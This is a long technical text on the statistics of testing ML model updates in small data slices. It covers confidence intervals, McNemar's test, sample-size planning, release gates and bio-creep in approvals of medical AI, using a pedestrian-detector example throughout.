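When a slice has few cases, chance alone can make its score misleading. If a model finds all 20 pedestrians in a slice, its true miss rate there could still be above 10%. If a candidate model finds three fewer of the 20 than the reference does, the two may be equally good. With simple statistics, we can estimate how wrong such scores could be and how many cases would be enough.

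### When the model has missed nothing

Suppose a model's true miss rate in a slice is p and its results on different pedestrians are independent. The chance that it finds all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which a perfect score would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. The bound is therefore about 3/n, known as the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons as a reminder that zero complications in a few patients doesn't prove an operation safe. They give it for n above 30, but it is usable below that. For 20 pedestrians it gives 15%, compared with an exact bound of 13.9%.

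To show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 1%, a model has to detect 299 pedestrians without a miss. A test that allows one miss needs 473 pedestrians. Even a model well within the limit will often fail the 299-pedestrian test. With a true miss rate of 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of detecting all 299, and with a true rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%.

A Bayesian analysis instead combines the result with a *prior*, which describes how likely each miss rate seemed before the test. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that real prior information is especially valuable when there have been no failures, because priors meant to be neutral can give different estimates. After 20 finds and no misses, the mean estimated miss rate is 4.5% with a prior that treats all miss rates as equally likely, and 2.4% with the Jeffreys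 prior, another standard choice. They also warn that using the upper bound as a cautious estimate can distort later calculations. For example, it would rank a slice with no misses in 20 cases (upper bound 15%) as worse than one with 100 misses in 1,000 (10%).

Using the reference model's results as prior information about the updated model assumes that the update changed little, which is what the test is supposed to check.

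### Intervals around a measured recall

Once a model has missed something, testers can report a *95% confidence interval*, a range calculated by a method that should include the true value in 95% of repeated tests. The textbook version, called the Wald interval, is

recall ± 1.96 × √(recall × (1 − recall) / n)

In the *QureRadEmbed* chest X-ray results, the model found 22 of the 24 cases with one label. The Wald interval for its sensitivity on that label runs from 81% to 103%, but sensitivity cannot exceed 100%. The Wilson interval, which contains the true values that fit the observed count reasonably well, runs from 74% to 98%.

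André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, tested confidence interval methods on realistic medical data. They used the results of 19 models on each of 12 classification tasks, and another 19 on each of 12 segmentation tasks. For each model and task, they fitted a smooth distribution to the results and treated it as the truth, then drew up to 10,000 artificial test sets from it and counted how often the intervals contained the true score. The Wald interval did poorly. For accuracy, the Wilson interval was best with 25 or fewer cases. With more cases, the percentile bootstrap, which recomputes the score on random resamples of the test set, was about as good.

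A confidence interval 10 points wide typically required about 250 images for classification and 50 for segmentation. Segmentation needs fewer because each image yields a score based on thousands of pixels, while a classified image is only right or wrong. For sensitivity, only patients with the disease count towards the 250. Intervals failed most often on imbalanced test sets. With 50 images and the percentile bootstrap, every severe failure of an accuracy interval came from a dataset with unequal classes.

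### McNemar's test

Comparing two models on the same cases starts with the number of negative flips, b, and the number of positive flips, c. Cases that both models get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference in their number of correct answers.

If the update has not changed the true recall, a flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Of b + c tosses, the expected number of negative flips is (b + c)/2, with a standard deviation of √(b + c)/2. The distance between the actual and expected numbers, measured in standard deviations, is

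z = (b − (b + c)/2) / (√(b + c)/2) = (b − c) / √(b + c)

This is *McNemar's test*, published in 1947. By chance alone, z would be beyond about 2 in either direction less than 5% of the time. In the running example, the candidate has 40 negative and 10 positive flips among the 200 pedestrians at night in rain, so z = 30/√50 = 4.2. If negative and positive flips were equally likely, 50 flips would split at least this unevenly about once in 40,000 tests.

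The test indicates whether recall has changed, but a release decision also depends on how much. The change in recall is (c − b)/n, and its standard error, the typical size of its random error, is

√( ((b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²) / n )

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side:

| Slice | Cases | Negative flips | Positive flips | Change in recall (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
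| Night in rain | 200 | 40 | 10 | −15.0 | −21.6 to −8.4 |
| Night in rain, smaller test | 20 | 4 | 1 | −15.0 | −35.9 to +5.9 |
| All others | 9,800 | 294 | 490 | +2.0 | +1.4 to +2.6 |
| Total | 10,000 | 334 | 500 | +1.7 | +1.1 to +2.2 |

With 200 cases, the loss at night in rain is clearly real, though its size is uncertain by a factor of more than two. With 20 cases, the same measured loss is consistent with anything from a small gain to a very large loss. A report of "no significant difference" on those 20 pedestrians would be accurate but would give no assurance of safety. The release rule has to specify who bears the burden of proof, because that determines whether the candidate may be released on such evidence.

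The interval for 20 cases is also rough, because its formula relies on the same approximation as the Wald interval. The test itself can be calculated exactly for small samples. If a fair coin is tossed five times, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 4 to 1 is 12/32, or 0.375. The chance of a 5-to-0 split is 2/32, or 0.0625, so with five flips the exact two-sided test cannot reach the 5% level, however bad the candidate is.

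Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against the exact test for this reason. With 10 to 30 pairs, its false-alarm rate averaged 0.9% instead of the intended 5%, so it also misses real differences. They prefer the *mid-p* version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. Its false-alarm rate stayed below 5% in all 9,595 situations they examined, and it needed fewer cases than the exact test to detect a difference. For 4 flips against 1, it gives a p-value of 0.22.

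Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend a one-sided exact test, which tests only for losses. In the small example, this halves the exact p-value (the chance of a result at least this extreme if nothing had changed) to 0.19. In safety testing, overlooking a loss is usually worse than investigating a false alarm, which favours a one-sided mid-p test. The mid-p test gives a p-value of 0.11, which is still far from proof of a loss.

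Kübler and colleagues' experiments with language models also show that a flip count alone is not enough to tell whether a model has lost accuracy. Two 8-bit versions of one model flipped about the same share of 25,282 answers, 8.7% and 9.0%, but the first lost no accuracy while the second lost 0.79 percentage points (p = 0.00002).

### Planning the number of cases

A team should choose the number of cases before the test, based on the smallest loss it needs to detect. The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a loss of that size, and 80% is a common target. If f is the share of cases that flip in either direction and d is the loss in recall, a two-sided test at the 5% level needs about

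n = (1.96 × √f + 0.84 × √(f − d²))² / d²

The table applies this to a fall in recall from 95% to 90%. For separate samples, it uses the corresponding standard formula.

| Comparison | Negative flips | Positive flips | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same cases, no positive flips | 5% | 0% | 155 |
| Same cases, some flips each way | 7% | 2% | 280 |
| Same cases, unrelated errors | 9.5% | 4.5% | 440 |
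| Separate cases for each model | – | – | 430 per model, 860 in all |

Testing both models on the same cases therefore saves at least half the labelling, and often more. A given loss is easier to detect when fewer cases flip. An int8 candidate usually flips fewer cases than a retrained one, so a smaller test can reveal the same loss. A team can estimate f from an earlier update or from the flips between two models trained with different seeds.

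Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, turn the calculation round to find the smallest loss that a given test can reliably detect:

smallest detectable loss ≈ 2.8 × √(f/n)

At night in rain, where the flip rate f is 25%, the smallest detectable loss is about 10 points with 200 cases and 31 points with 20. Zhuang and colleagues applied the formula to their own comparison of four language models before and after 4-bit quantization, on four sets of questions. With 500 questions per comparison and an assumed flip rate of 10%, the smallest detectable loss was 4.0 points, but the largest change they had measured was 3.2 points. They couldn't check the assumed rate or run McNemar's test because they had saved only total scores. A team should save both models' results on every case so that it can do both.

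### Published comparisons in medical imaging

Few medical imaging papers do these calculations. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2024) reviewed all 221 segmentation papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference in the field, in *Confidence intervals uncovered*. Only one paper reported confidence intervals, and 55% gave no measure of variability. The team could reconstruct approximate intervals for 77 papers. Their median width was 0.03 on the Dice score, which measures overlap from 0 to 1, while the median gap between the best method and the runner-up was 0.01.

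Two methods tested on the same images can have wide, overlapping uncertainty intervals and still differ reliably, because the same images are hard for both. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) accounted for this by estimating how closely the results of competing methods agree, then calculated the probability that each paper's winner was not really better than the runner-up. That probability exceeded 5% in 86% of classification papers and 53% of segmentation papers.

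The agreement figures came from other datasets because the papers didn't publish results for each image, but the conclusion held over a range of plausible values. This conclusion also fits the flip formula. The median classification test had 500 images, and the median gain was one point of accuracy. If 10% of images flip between two methods, the standard error is 1.4 points, which is larger than the gain. By the 2025 study's estimate, demonstrating a one-point gain takes at least eight times as many images, or about 4,000.

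### Frames from the same clip

All these formulas assume independent cases, but a pedestrian who is hard to see in one video frame is usually hard to see in the next. If each clip contributes m objects and results within a clip have a correlation of ρ, the *effective sample size* is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Suppose the 200 pedestrians at night in rain come from 20 clips with 10 in each, and ρ is 0.3. They then count as 200/3.7, or about 54, independent cases. The 95% interval for the change in recall widens by a factor of √3.7, or about 1.9, from [−22, −8] points to [−28, −2]. ρ must be the correlation between flips, where a negative flip counts as −1, a positive flip as +1 and anything else as 0. This may be lower than the correlation between misses, because a pedestrian whom both models miss in every frame produces no flips.

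Labelling more frames from the same clips helps very little, and adding ten new clips helps more than labelling a thousand more frames from old ones. With ρ = 0.3, 20 clips provide the equivalent of at most 20/0.3, or about 67, independent cases, however many objects each clip supplies.

Testers can account for the correlation without estimating ρ by applying the bootstrap to whole clips. A program draws 20 clips at random from the 20, allowing repeats, and computes the change in recall on all their objects. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. In medicine, the same method applies to patients with several scans. Unnoticed duplicates cause a similar problem. Ahmed and Abbas found 8,672 duplicate relationships in their collection of 117,546 plant photographs, and 3,233 of these were between images in different splits of the original training,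 validation and test data.

### Testing many slices

If a team tests 100 slices at the 5% level and the update has changed nothing, about five will show a significant difference by chance. The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so the p-value for each slice must be below 0.05%. The loss in the running example is still well below this threshold, at 0.002%. But the chance of detecting the fall from 95% to 90% with 280 cases drops from 80% to 24%. Restoring it to 80% would take about 670 cases in every slice.

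A less strict method limits the share of false alarms among the slices it flags. It sorts the 100 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05%, the second with 0.10%, and so on. It then flags every slice up to the last one whose p-value is below its limit. On average, at most about 5% of the flagged slices will be false alarms if the tests are independent or related in certain ways. André and colleagues used this method for 3,078 tests.

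Kübler and colleagues propose several ways to reach one verdict from many tests. The *pooled* test adds up all the flips, which works well if the loss is spread across slices. It would miss the loss in the running example, because 334 negative flips against 500 positive ones look like an improvement. The *max drop* test uses only the slice with the strongest evidence of a loss. A program decides the direction of each flip by coin toss, repeats this thousands of times, and records how often the worst simulated slice looks at least as bad as the real worst slice. If slices overlap, the program should toss one coin per pedestrian, so that a pedestrian has the same result in every slice. A third test, Fisher's method, combines the p-values of all slices. It is a compromise between the other two, but it requires independent slices.

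In one of the study's comparisons, a language model with 8-bit weights had a pooled p-value of 0.21 and a max-drop p-value of 0.014, which suggests a loss confined to one set of questions. But the study compared 17 model versions, so one result like this could be chance.

It is often better to use the first round of tests to flag slices and then retest only those on new cases, so that only the flagged slices need extra data. A second test at the 5% level removes about 95% of the false alarms, but a real loss with an 80% chance of detection in each round has only a 64% chance of being detected in both. A few slices that the hazard analysis named in advance, such as pedestrians at night in rain, can be exempt from the correction, since a false alarm there is much less serious than an overlooked loss.

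A slice chosen after seeing the errors needs to be tested on new cases. Ahmed and Abbas's small int8 model and their large reference model were about equally accurate, with 105 negative and 97 positive flips (p = 0.62). After noticing errors on fruit, they found that average recall in the classes with "fruit" in their names had fallen by 7.0 points (95% interval −12.4 to −1.7). That interval excludes zero, but it isn't corrected for the other patterns they might have noticed, so they rightly present the result as a hypothesis to test.

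### Using the same test set for every release

A frozen test set gradually becomes less reliable as a team reuses it to choose models, even if none of its images enter the training data. Suppose 20 candidate models have the same true recall at night in rain, and any two of them disagree on 20% of the 200 pedestrians. Their measured recalls will then vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, and the best of the 20 will score about 4 points above its true recall on average. A team that releases the best-scoring model could therefore miss a real loss of that size. Christodoulou and colleagues (2025) identify testing many models on one test set and reporting the best as a common cause of false claims.

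If engineers study the test's failures and collect similar training images, the next candidate will improve on those failures more than on night rain in general. After several releases, the test score overstates how well the model does on new roads.

The best protection is to use one test set for everyday development and another only for the final release decision, and to replace part of the second set regularly. Replacing cases makes scores from different years hard to compare, but a regression test still works because the team can run both the reference and the candidate on the new cases. It also helps to record how many candidates have been through the final test, since the more there are, the more of the best score may be luck.

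### Collecting rare cases deliberately

Pedestrians at night in rain are 2% of the running example, so a random sample would need about 14,000 pedestrians to include 280 of them. For a disease that affects one patient in 1,000, finding 280 cases would take 280,000 scans. It is more practical to look for rare cases, by driving on rainy nights or searching hospital records for the diagnosis.

This works if the collected cases resemble those that occur in use. Two nights on one road would provide enough pedestrians but too little variety. Using the reference model to find cases is worse. If a team runs the reference detector over unlabelled video and keeps only the pedestrians it finds, the reference will have perfect recall on that set, and any flips by the candidate will be negative.

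Adding rare cases also distorts the overall average. As shown earlier, the candidate's overall recall would be 78.5% instead of 91.5% if half the test set showed night rain. Weighting each slice by its real share corrects this, but the team has to know the real shares, and reweighting adds no information about the rare slice.

Unequal weights within a slice make the sample less informative. Suppose 180 of 200 rainy-night cases show drizzle and 20 show heavy rain, but the two are equally common on the road. The 20 heavy-rain cases must then count for half the estimate, which makes it only about as precise as one from 72 equally weighted cases.

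Kübler and colleagues suggest shortening a test by removing cases that are unlikely to flip. They ran a language model ten times with some randomness and dropped questions whose result never changed, which cut a test from 12,032 questions to 6,807. The shorter test kept 86% of the flips caused by 4-bit weights and 89% of those caused by another form of quantization. A vision team could do the same with pedestrians whose scores are far from the threshold. But the 14% of 4-bit flips that were lost were on questions that had seemed safe, and int8 clipping is known to cause failures on cases that used to be easy, so a shortened test is better suited to screening many candidate models than to approving one.

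### Borrowing information from other slices

Slices that combine several attributes are small in medicine too. Masroor and colleagues used a skin-lesion dataset with about 995 test images. Splitting these by sex and four age bands leaves an average of 124 images per group, and only the images of malignant lesions count towards sensitivity.

A *hierarchical model* estimates all the slices together, on the assumption that an update affects similar slices in similar ways. In its simplest form, the estimate for one slice is

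w × (change measured in the slice) + (1 − w) × (average change in similar slices)

with w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error in the slice, and τ is the standard deviation of the true changes across slices, which the model estimates from the data. When a slice has many cases, s is small and the estimate stays close to the slice's own result. When it has few, the estimate moves towards the average.

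Suppose similar slices gained 1 point on average and τ is 5 points. With 200 pedestrians at night in rain, s is 3.4 points, w is 0.69, and the estimated loss shrinks from 15 points to 10. With 20 pedestrians, s is 10.7 points, w is 0.18, and the estimated loss shrinks to 1.9 points, while the 95% interval for the change narrows from [−36, +6] to [−11, +7] points.

The added precision comes entirely from assuming that night rain is like the other slices. If headlights on wet roads cause clipping that occurs nowhere else, the hierarchical model will treat most of the resulting loss as noise. The result also depends heavily on τ. With a τ of 15, the estimated loss on the same 20 pedestrians is 9.6 points instead of 1.9. Hierarchical estimates are a poor basis for declaring a rare, dangerous slice safe, but they are useful for ranking slices by how urgently they need more data, because they keep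 tiny slices from filling both ends of the list by chance.

### Simulated cases

The Gaussian process that Li and colleagues used to map detector performance in simulated weather also uses information from similar levels of fog, rain and darkness. It worked well within one set of scenes but was harder to apply to a new view, even on a drive it already had data from. Using similar-looking frames, its predictions of whether a detector would pass were correct for 78% of weather settings with no tests on the new view, and for 82% after four tests.

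Simulation can supply any number of rainy nights, but ten rainy versions of one pedestrian form a cluster, like ten frames from one clip. Adding simulated images also reduces only the random error. If the simulated rain lacks the reflections that cause the candidate to miss people, the measured recall will be too high no matter how many images are used. Showing a miss rate below 1% on real rainy nights therefore requires 299 real pedestrians recorded in those conditions.

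## Rules for accepting or rejecting an update

A *release gate* is a set of criteria, fixed before the test, that a candidate must meet to be deployed. A candidate can pass one gate and fail another on the same measurements. Some common gates would accept the candidate in the running example, which raises recall over all 10,000 pedestrians from 89.8% to 91.5% but lowers it from 80% to 65% for the 200 at night in rain.

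### The main rules

The limits in this table are illustrative, and the list in the last row holds pedestrians that the reference model finds:

| Rule | Candidate's result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Overall recall may not fall | Up 1.7 points | Pass |
| Recall at night in rain must be at least 75% | 65% | Fail |
| Recall at night in rain may fall by at most 5 points | Down 15 points | Fail |
| At most 5% negative flips overall | 3.3% | Pass |
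| At most 10% negative flips in any slice | 20% at night in rain | Fail |
| No misses on a list of 20 pedestrians at night in rain | About 5 misses expected | Almost certain fail |

A minimum recall, or *floor*, is easy to explain and means the same thing at every release, but it ignores the reference's recall. With a floor of 75%, a candidate passes even if recall falls from 95% to 76%. If the reference finds only 60% of the pedestrians in a slice, a candidate that finds 70% fails, and the worse model stays in use.

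A *non-inferiority margin* is the largest loss that the rule tolerates, measured from the reference. It blocks the fall from 95% to 76% and allows the improvement from 60% to 70%. However, a margin in percentage points permits a larger relative increase in misses when the reference misses less. When the reference misses 20% of pedestrians, a loss of 5 points raises misses by a quarter, but when it misses 5%, the same loss doubles them. Heart drug trials have a similar problem. *Assessment of Noninferiority Margins in Cardiovascular Medicine Trials* reports that almost a quarter of the analyses with margins stated as absolute differences gave a different result after the margin was recalculated. A team can avoid the problem by also limiting the relative increase in misses.

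A cap on negative flips has to allow for the flips that a new random seed causes. In the running example, retraining the reference with different seeds produced about 12 negative flips among the 200 pedestrians at night in rain, or 6%. A cap of 5% in that slice would block most retrained models, including ones as good as the reference. The cap can be lower for an int8 candidate made without retraining.

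An update is rejected if it fails any case on a must-pass list, so differences between training seeds can affect this rule too. Suppose a retrained model is as good as the reference overall but misses 12 of the 160 pedestrians that the reference finds. It has only about a one-in-five chance of finding all 20 pedestrians on a list drawn at random from those 160. The list should therefore contain cases that any acceptable model finds easily, such as a person in plain view 10 metres ahead, so that a miss suggests a serious fault. The list can't show that recall has held up on harder cases, so it supplements the slice rules.

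### MLPerf's accuracy targets

The MLPerf benchmarks, which the industry consortium MLCommons runs to compare the speed of AI hardware, are a prominent example of accepting a network based only on its overall score. In the main division, companies run the same reference network and may convert it to int8 but not retrain it. The converted network must keep a set share of the full-precision score, so that companies can't gain speed by losing too much accuracy.

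The object-detection targets in version 6.0 of MLPerf Inference come from MLCommons (2026). MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* for edge devices gives the medical target, and MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* for cars gives the driving ones. The reference scores for the driving networks are in MLCommons' *MLPerf Automotive Benchmarks*. The last column is the product of score and share:

| Benchmark and task | Reference score | Share to keep | Lowest passing score |
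|---|---|---|---|
| Inference 6.0, objects in photographs, default | 0.534 mAP | 95% | 0.507 |
| Inference 6.0, same task, high accuracy | 0.534 mAP | 99% | 0.529 |
| Inference 5.1, kidney tumours in CT scans | 0.863 Dice | 99% or 99.9% | 0.855 or 0.862 |
| Automotive 0.5, boxes in camera images | 0.718 mAP | 99.9% | 0.717 |
| Automotive 0.5, a class for every pixel | 0.924 mean IoU | 99.9% | 0.923 |
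| Automotive 0.5, boxes in 3D | 0.268 mAP | 99% | 0.266 |

Version 5.1 of MLPerf Inference had a different detector, and an entry had to keep 99% of its score. The default for the new one is 95%, and MLCommons describes the 99% tier as the one for mission-critical applications. (By September 2026 NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* page was citing results from version 6.1, so these targets may not be the latest.)

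*MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues, 2025) explains how the group chose the accuracy targets for the driving models. Published low-precision versions of the 3D network had kept more than 99% of its accuracy but less than 99.9%, so the group set the target at 99%. It set the target at 99.9% for the other two models, which are convolutional networks and usually convert to low precision with little loss. The targets therefore reflect what companies can achieve without retraining and aren't estimates of how much loss is safe.

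Suppose a team used the same shares as a release gate for pedestrian recall. The reference finds 8,980 of the 10,000 pedestrians, 160 of them at night in rain. If all the losses fall on that 2% slice and nothing else changes, the rule allows the following:

| Share to keep | Pedestrians the candidate may lose | Lowest possible recall at night in rain |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 449 | 0% |
| 99% | 89 | 35.5% |
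| 99.9% | 8 | 76.0% |

The 99.9% rule can be almost as protective as a slice rule, but only if recall in other conditions stays the same. The candidate in the running example finds 196 more pedestrians in other conditions, so it could miss every pedestrian at night in rain and still pass. An aggregate rule is therefore safer for int8 conversion, which rarely brings large gains, than for retraining.

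With mAP, the rule can also permit the loss of a whole class. MLPerf's detection test has 80 classes, which count equally toward mAP. A model can keep 95% of its mAP while four classes of average difficulty fall to zero, or keep 99% while one class loses 43 points of average precision.

Aggregate rules do catch conversions that do broad damage. The driving network that kept only 48% of its bicycle score after int8 conversion also kept only 93% of its mean score, which would fail even the 95% target. MLPerf is meant to compare chips, and one overall score is reasonable for that purpose. But Shojaei and colleagues themselves warn that an optimization for speed may work in some driving scenarios and fail in others.

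### The burden of proof

Every rule also has to deal with chance. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) distinguishes three ways to do so, here with a margin of 5 points:

- **Measured loss.** Release the candidate if the measured loss is at most 5 points.
- **No detected harm.** Block the candidate only if the test shows a loss of more than 5 points, meaning that the whole confidence interval lies beyond the margin.
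- **Non-inferiority.** Release the candidate only if the test excludes a loss of more than 5 points, meaning that the whole interval lies within the margin.

The last two rules agree when the slice is large and the loss is clear. They disagree when the slice is small:

| Pedestrians at night in rain | Change in recall (points) | 95% interval | No detected harm | Non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
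| 200 | −15 | −21.6 to −8.4 | Block | Block |
| 20 | −15 | −35.9 to +5.9 | Release | Block |

If a candidate finds three fewer of 20 pedestrians than the reference does, the test can't show that recall has fallen. A rule that blocks an update only when a loss is shown would therefore release the candidate. A rule that releases an update only when a loss beyond the margin is excluded would block it, because the true loss could be 36 percentage points.

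*Certifying Model Upgrades* gives a worked example in which the rules produce very different results. The true loss is 0.20, the margin is 0.05, and the standard error is 0.10, close to that of the 20-pedestrian test. If the measurement error is normally distributed, the no-detected-harm rule releases this bad candidate 56% of the time and the non-inferiority rule releases it 0.08% of the time. By the same calculation, a rule based on the measured loss alone would release it about 7% of the time.

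The no-detected-harm rule also rewards poor testing, because a smaller test is less likely to show a loss. China's medical device regulator, the NMPA, has a rule with this weakness. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, retraining on new data counts as a major change only if performance differs significantly from that of the last registered version. Otherwise the manufacturer handles the update under its own quality system, without a new submission. A manufacturer with only 20 cases of a rare disease will seldom find a significant difference. However, the NMPA normally reviews every change to the algorithm itself, whatever the test results.

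The two rules differ more when many slices are tested. Correcting for 100 slices raises the evidence needed to count a loss as real, which makes release easier under the no-detected-harm rule. In the worked example, the correction would raise the chance of releasing the bad candidate from 56% to 96%. The non-inferiority rule needs no correction if every slice has to pass, because a candidate with an unacceptable loss in one slice can be released only if it passes the test for that slice.

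### What strict rules cost

The non-inferiority rule blocks many good updates. Suppose a retrained candidate is exactly as good as the reference at night in rain, but the seed changes 6% of cases from right to wrong and another 6% from wrong to right. On 200 pedestrians, the 95% interval then extends about 4.8 points to either side of the measured change. It excludes a 5-point loss only if the candidate does at least about as well as the reference on those pedestrians, which happens about half the time. A candidate that is truly 2 points better would still fail about one time in five.

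With a 5-point margin, a test needs about 380 pedestrians to give a candidate as good as the current model an 80% chance of passing. With a 10-point margin, it needs about 95. Ruling out a 5-point loss takes 59 pedestrians even if no result flips, so 20 are too few to pass any candidate. If a good candidate has an 80% chance of passing each of ten slices and the results are independent, it passes all ten only 11% of the time.

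Floors can be too strict in the same way. The reference model's recall of 80% on 200 pedestrians has a 95% interval from 74% to 85%. If a rule required proof that recall exceeds 75%, this model would fail, even though it is already in use.

*BRIDGE* (2026) proposes a gate to block false improvements and compares it with a naive rule in four settings. Of the updates that the naive rule accepted, 34% to 57% gained no more than 0.005, the researchers' threshold for a worthwhile gain. But the stricter gate accepted only 34% to 80% as many worthwhile updates as the naive rule did. In one setting, it accepted 25 worthwhile updates per 100 decisions, while the naive rule accepted 60. These figures concern overall gains and come from analyses that the researchers added after the main ones. A gate that also protected rare slices would probably block more updates.

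Delay puts people at risk if the reference is the worse model overall. In the running example, the reference misses 166 more pedestrians per 10,000 than the candidate does, and it will continue to miss pedestrians at that higher rate until a better candidate passes.

### Trading a loss in one slice for gains elsewhere

The case for releasing the candidate is that it misses fewer people. It adds 30 misses at night in rain and removes 196 elsewhere. If a miss at night in rain is w times as harmful as any other, the weighted misses are 40w + 980 for the reference and 70w + 784 for the candidate. The two are equal when w is about 6.5, so anyone who thinks w is lower should prefer the candidate, as long as the test set has the same mix of conditions as the road.

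A rule that no slice may get worse also becomes impossible to satisfy as the number of slices grows, because almost any update makes some slice slightly worse. A one-point loss on distant trucks in snow is a poor reason to withhold a large improvement on pedestrians.

The argument is weaker for a 15-point loss in a dangerous condition. The 196 extra pedestrians found may mostly be far away or on the pavement, where a miss seldom leads to a collision. The people who gain also differ from those who lose, since someone who walks home on rainy nights benefits little from better detection at noon. Blocking an update need not mean giving up its gains, because the team can retrain with more night-rain images and try again.

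It may be possible to keep the candidate's gains without accepting its losses. *Certifying Model Upgrades* combines slice-by-slice certificates with a fallback to the version in use. A car that used the reference at night in rain and the candidate in all other conditions would find 9,176 of the 10,000 pedestrians, more than either model alone. The car would have to recognize the condition reliably and store both models. This makes little sense for an int8 candidate if the network was converted to fit on a chip that can't run the original.

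A reasonable acceptance rule sets a minimum score and a non-inferiority margin for each of the few test slices identified in the hazard analysis, and gains on other slices can't make up for failing either one. For the remaining slices, the team can allow small losses and compare weighted totals, provided it chooses the weights before seeing the results. Otherwise, someone can nearly always find weights that favour the updated model.

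### Slow decline over repeated updates

A margin limits the loss from one update, but losses can add up if each version is compared only with the one before it. With a margin of 5 points, three updates can lower recall at night in rain from 80% to 65% without breaking the rule, even though the same rule would block a single update that lost 15 points.

Requiring statistical proof slows this decline but doesn't stop it. A candidate at the edge of the margin will rarely pass, but one with a smaller loss often will. In the test with 380 pedestrians, a candidate that is truly one point worse has about a 60% chance of passing.

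Drug researchers call the problem *bio-creep*. If one trial shows that drug B is not much worse than drug A, and a later trial shows that drug C is not much worse than drug B, neither trial compares C with A or with a placebo. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine trials, recommends basing the margin at least partly on the original placebo-controlled evidence. In medical AI, such a decline could also go unnoticed after release. According to *AEGIS*, the US Food and Drug Administration's adverse event database can't capture gradual degradation, because it isn't a reportable event.

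#### The simulations of Feng, Emerson and Simon

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated a manufacturer that keeps proposing new versions of a diagnostic classifier. An update was acceptable if it was at most 5 points worse on both sensitivity and specificity and better on at least one. They compared six policies:

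- **Fixed** keeps the original version for ever.
- **Blind** approves everything.
- **Reset** compares each proposal with the latest approved version.
- **Baseline** compares each proposal with the original version.
- **BAC** compares each proposal with every version approved so far. It also limits the expected number of bad approvals, here to 0.2 in any window of 15 time steps.
- **BABR** makes the same comparisons but loosens the limit whenever a new version proves better than earlier ones.

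In one scenario, the proposals slowly got worse. Each was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures took turns. Every step was acceptable by itself, but after two steps both measures were 1.25 points lower. In another, the proposals improved for 15 steps, then alternately got worse and better every ten steps. In a third, the manufacturer kept retraining one model on a growing set of patients. The table gives mean sensitivity over 50 simulated runs:

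| Policy | Slow decline, final version | Ups and downs, final version | Growing data, average over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Blind | – | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

The Reset policy failed under slow decline because each approved update became the standard for the next, so the standard fell with every approval. It approved about nine updates per run, and sensitivity and specificity both ended about 7 points below the original model's. The policies that still compared updates with the original model lost about 1 point.

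A rule that compares updates only with the original model can approve one that is worse than the current version. In the scenario where the proposed updates rose and fell in quality, the original had a sensitivity of about 70%. Once an approved version had reached 80%, a proposal at 75% was clearly worse for patients but still beat the original. Baseline, which makes only this comparison, approved about 42 updates per run, and its performance rose and fell with the proposals. A sound rule therefore needs to compare each update with both the original and previously approved versions, as BAC and BABR do.

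The price was slower improvement. In the growing-data scenario, every policy except Fixed ended with a sensitivity of about 95%, but BAC and BABR took longer to get there, so their average was almost 10 points below that of approving everything. A further scenario, in which each proposal was 4 points better than the current version, had a smaller gap, with averages of 79.0% for Blind, 77.1% for Reset and 75.7% for BABR. (The paper's text mentions a 4% difference between the final versions under Reset and BABR, but its results table has both at 80.2%.)

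The simulations show that bio-creep can happen, but they don't measure how often it does. The slow-decline scenario was designed to cause it, and a real manufacturer is unlikely to propose 200 progressively worse versions. Real evidence is scarce because, according to the review *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, updates to clinical prediction models have generally been one-off events. The simulated policies also used only overall sensitivity and specificity. The risk of bio-creep is higher in a rare slice, because most tests can't detect a decline of one point per update there.

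#### Replies and refinements

Pennello and colleagues published comments on the paper, as did Rose. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) replied in *Rejoinder to Discussions on “Approval policies for modifications to machine learning‐based software”*. They agreed that automatic approval would need substantial further work before anyone could use it safely, and maintained that policies that look harmless can allow bio-creep even when the patients stay the same.

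BAC and BABR lose their guarantees if conditions change. In a final set of simulations, every proposal was worse than the current version on average, but their rankings changed over time, so a proposal could look better at the moment of the test. BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this problem with ideas from online learning, the study of repeated decisions under changing conditions. A simpler safeguard, suggested in the 2019 paper, is a full review by human experts every couple of years, with the automatic policy operating in between.

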